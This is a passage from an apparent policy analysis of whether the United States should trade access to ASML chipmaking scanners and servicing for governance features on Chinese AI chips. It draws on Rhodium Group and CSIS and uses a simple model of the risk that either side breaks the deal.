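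The case for trading now is that the controls are losing their value. Once Chinese firms make immersion scanners in volume, by 2031 if UBS is right, an offer of ASML's machines will give Washington very little leverage. Washington would then have borne the diplomatic strain of the controls for years without getting anything from Beijing in return for lifting them.

The Trump administration used similar reasoning in July 2025, when it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China. According to *Back to the Future*, an analysis by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, officials argued that a fixed limit on the performance of chips sold to China would give Huawei the market once its own chips reached that limit. They preferred to raise the limit as Chinese chips improved. Rhodium Group doubted that the administration would extend this reasoning to chipmaking tools, since the aim was to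 slow Huawei and the tools help Huawei expand. The firm expected ASML and Tokyo Electron to make the argument anyway.

The argument for trading the tools before China can build its own is weaker than it first appears. The chance to trade will expire, but controls on scanners also limit how many chips China can make each year, whether or not anyone ever trades them for anything. The offer's value to China and the sellers' potential loss also fall together. If Chinese scanners are two years away, the sellers lose little by selling ten of ASML's, but China has little reason to make concessions for them. If they are five years away, China would concede more, and the sellers would lose more if it broke the deal.

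Rhodium Group also points out that if Washington relaxes its limits whenever Chinese products catch up, China can get the limits relaxed by supporting those products. Beijing could conclude that the fastest way to get ASML's scanners is to invest heavily in Aishengna.

How much the United States and its allies would give up also depends on how much the controls hold China back. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, which reviews the evidence up to late 2023, calls the idea that they can significantly slow Chinese chipmaking a hypothesis. In February 2023, for example, SMIC warned that trouble getting key equipment might delay mass production at a new $7.6 billion plant by one or two quarters. If the controls caused only delays of that length, lifting them would be a modest concession. Washington and its allies have tightened them since, however, and SMIC's 5 nm yields suggest that the lack of EUV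 has set it back by much more than a few months.

The argument that leverage expires is strongest for servicing. If the MATCH Act passes, permission to service Chinese scanners would be worth the most to Beijing in the first year or two, before fabs had hired away ASML's engineers and found other sources of parts. But Huawei would have only designs and prototypes to show in those years, which is bad for the sellers.

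### Washington could break the deal too

China would also have to decide whether to trust the United States. Rhodium Group's account of the H20 shows why this would be hard. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. In July the White House reversed course, and officials said for the first time that the ban had been meant as leverage in negotiations from the start. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, suggested that the reversal was in return for rare-earth magnets. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had told the Senate a few weeks earlier that there would be no such exchange.

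Rhodium Group distinguishes the controls it calls foundational, which are meant to hold back China's chip industry, from those Washington uses for bargaining. It classed the controls on chipmaking tools as foundational. Offering the tools in return for governance features would turn these controls into bargaining tools, and Chinese officials would have to consider how easily a later administration could reverse that change.

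The risk changes the yearly sum. Suppose that in any year there is a probability r that Washington stops the servicing and deliveries after Huawei has already built the features into that year's chips. China's expected gain is then

(1 − r) × [(100 − 60) + 10] − 30

With no risk of an American breach, the gain is 20, as before. It falls to 7.5 at a 25% risk and to zero at 40%. If unserviced output has risen to 70, a 25% risk eliminates the gain. Beijing could easily estimate the risk to be that high, given that sales of the H200 started and stopped within a year.

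The timing makes this worse. Huawei might not finish the features before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, so his successor would probably have to deliver most of what Trump had promised. Congress could also intervene at any point.

China's dependence on ASML would give it a reason to comply, but would also expose it to losses if Washington broke the deal. In the first example, the sellers' leverage and China's potential loss are the same 40 units. A cautious Chinese official who intended to keep the bargain would still stockpile laser parts, train local engineers and keep buying from Aishengna. These steps raise unserviced output, and once it passes 80, China no longer has a reason to comply. The sellers would see the same preparations whether Beijing planned to cheat or only feared being cheated, so the fear alone could end the deal. CSIS notes that Chinese views of the United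 States as a supplier have "understandably changed", and Rhodium Group says the past few years give Chinese companies good reason to hedge even when they can buy American chips.

Washington could also take slices of the kind Fearon describes. Governance features would give it new knowledge and influence, which it could use to ask for more. After getting location checks in exchange for servicing, it might make the next year's servicing depend on usage meters, and then on expiring licences. China would face a series of demands, each too small to be worth losing its scanners over.

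If the United States broke the deal, the harm to China would depend on which features it had accepted. If the chips only responded to location checks, Chinese data centres could stop responding as soon as ASML's engineers left. If the chips needed a licence signed by the United States, Washington could withhold servicing and licences together, and China would lose both its scanners' output and the use of accelerators it had already made. Even in the milder case, China could not take back what inspectors had learned about SMIC's yields and suppliers.
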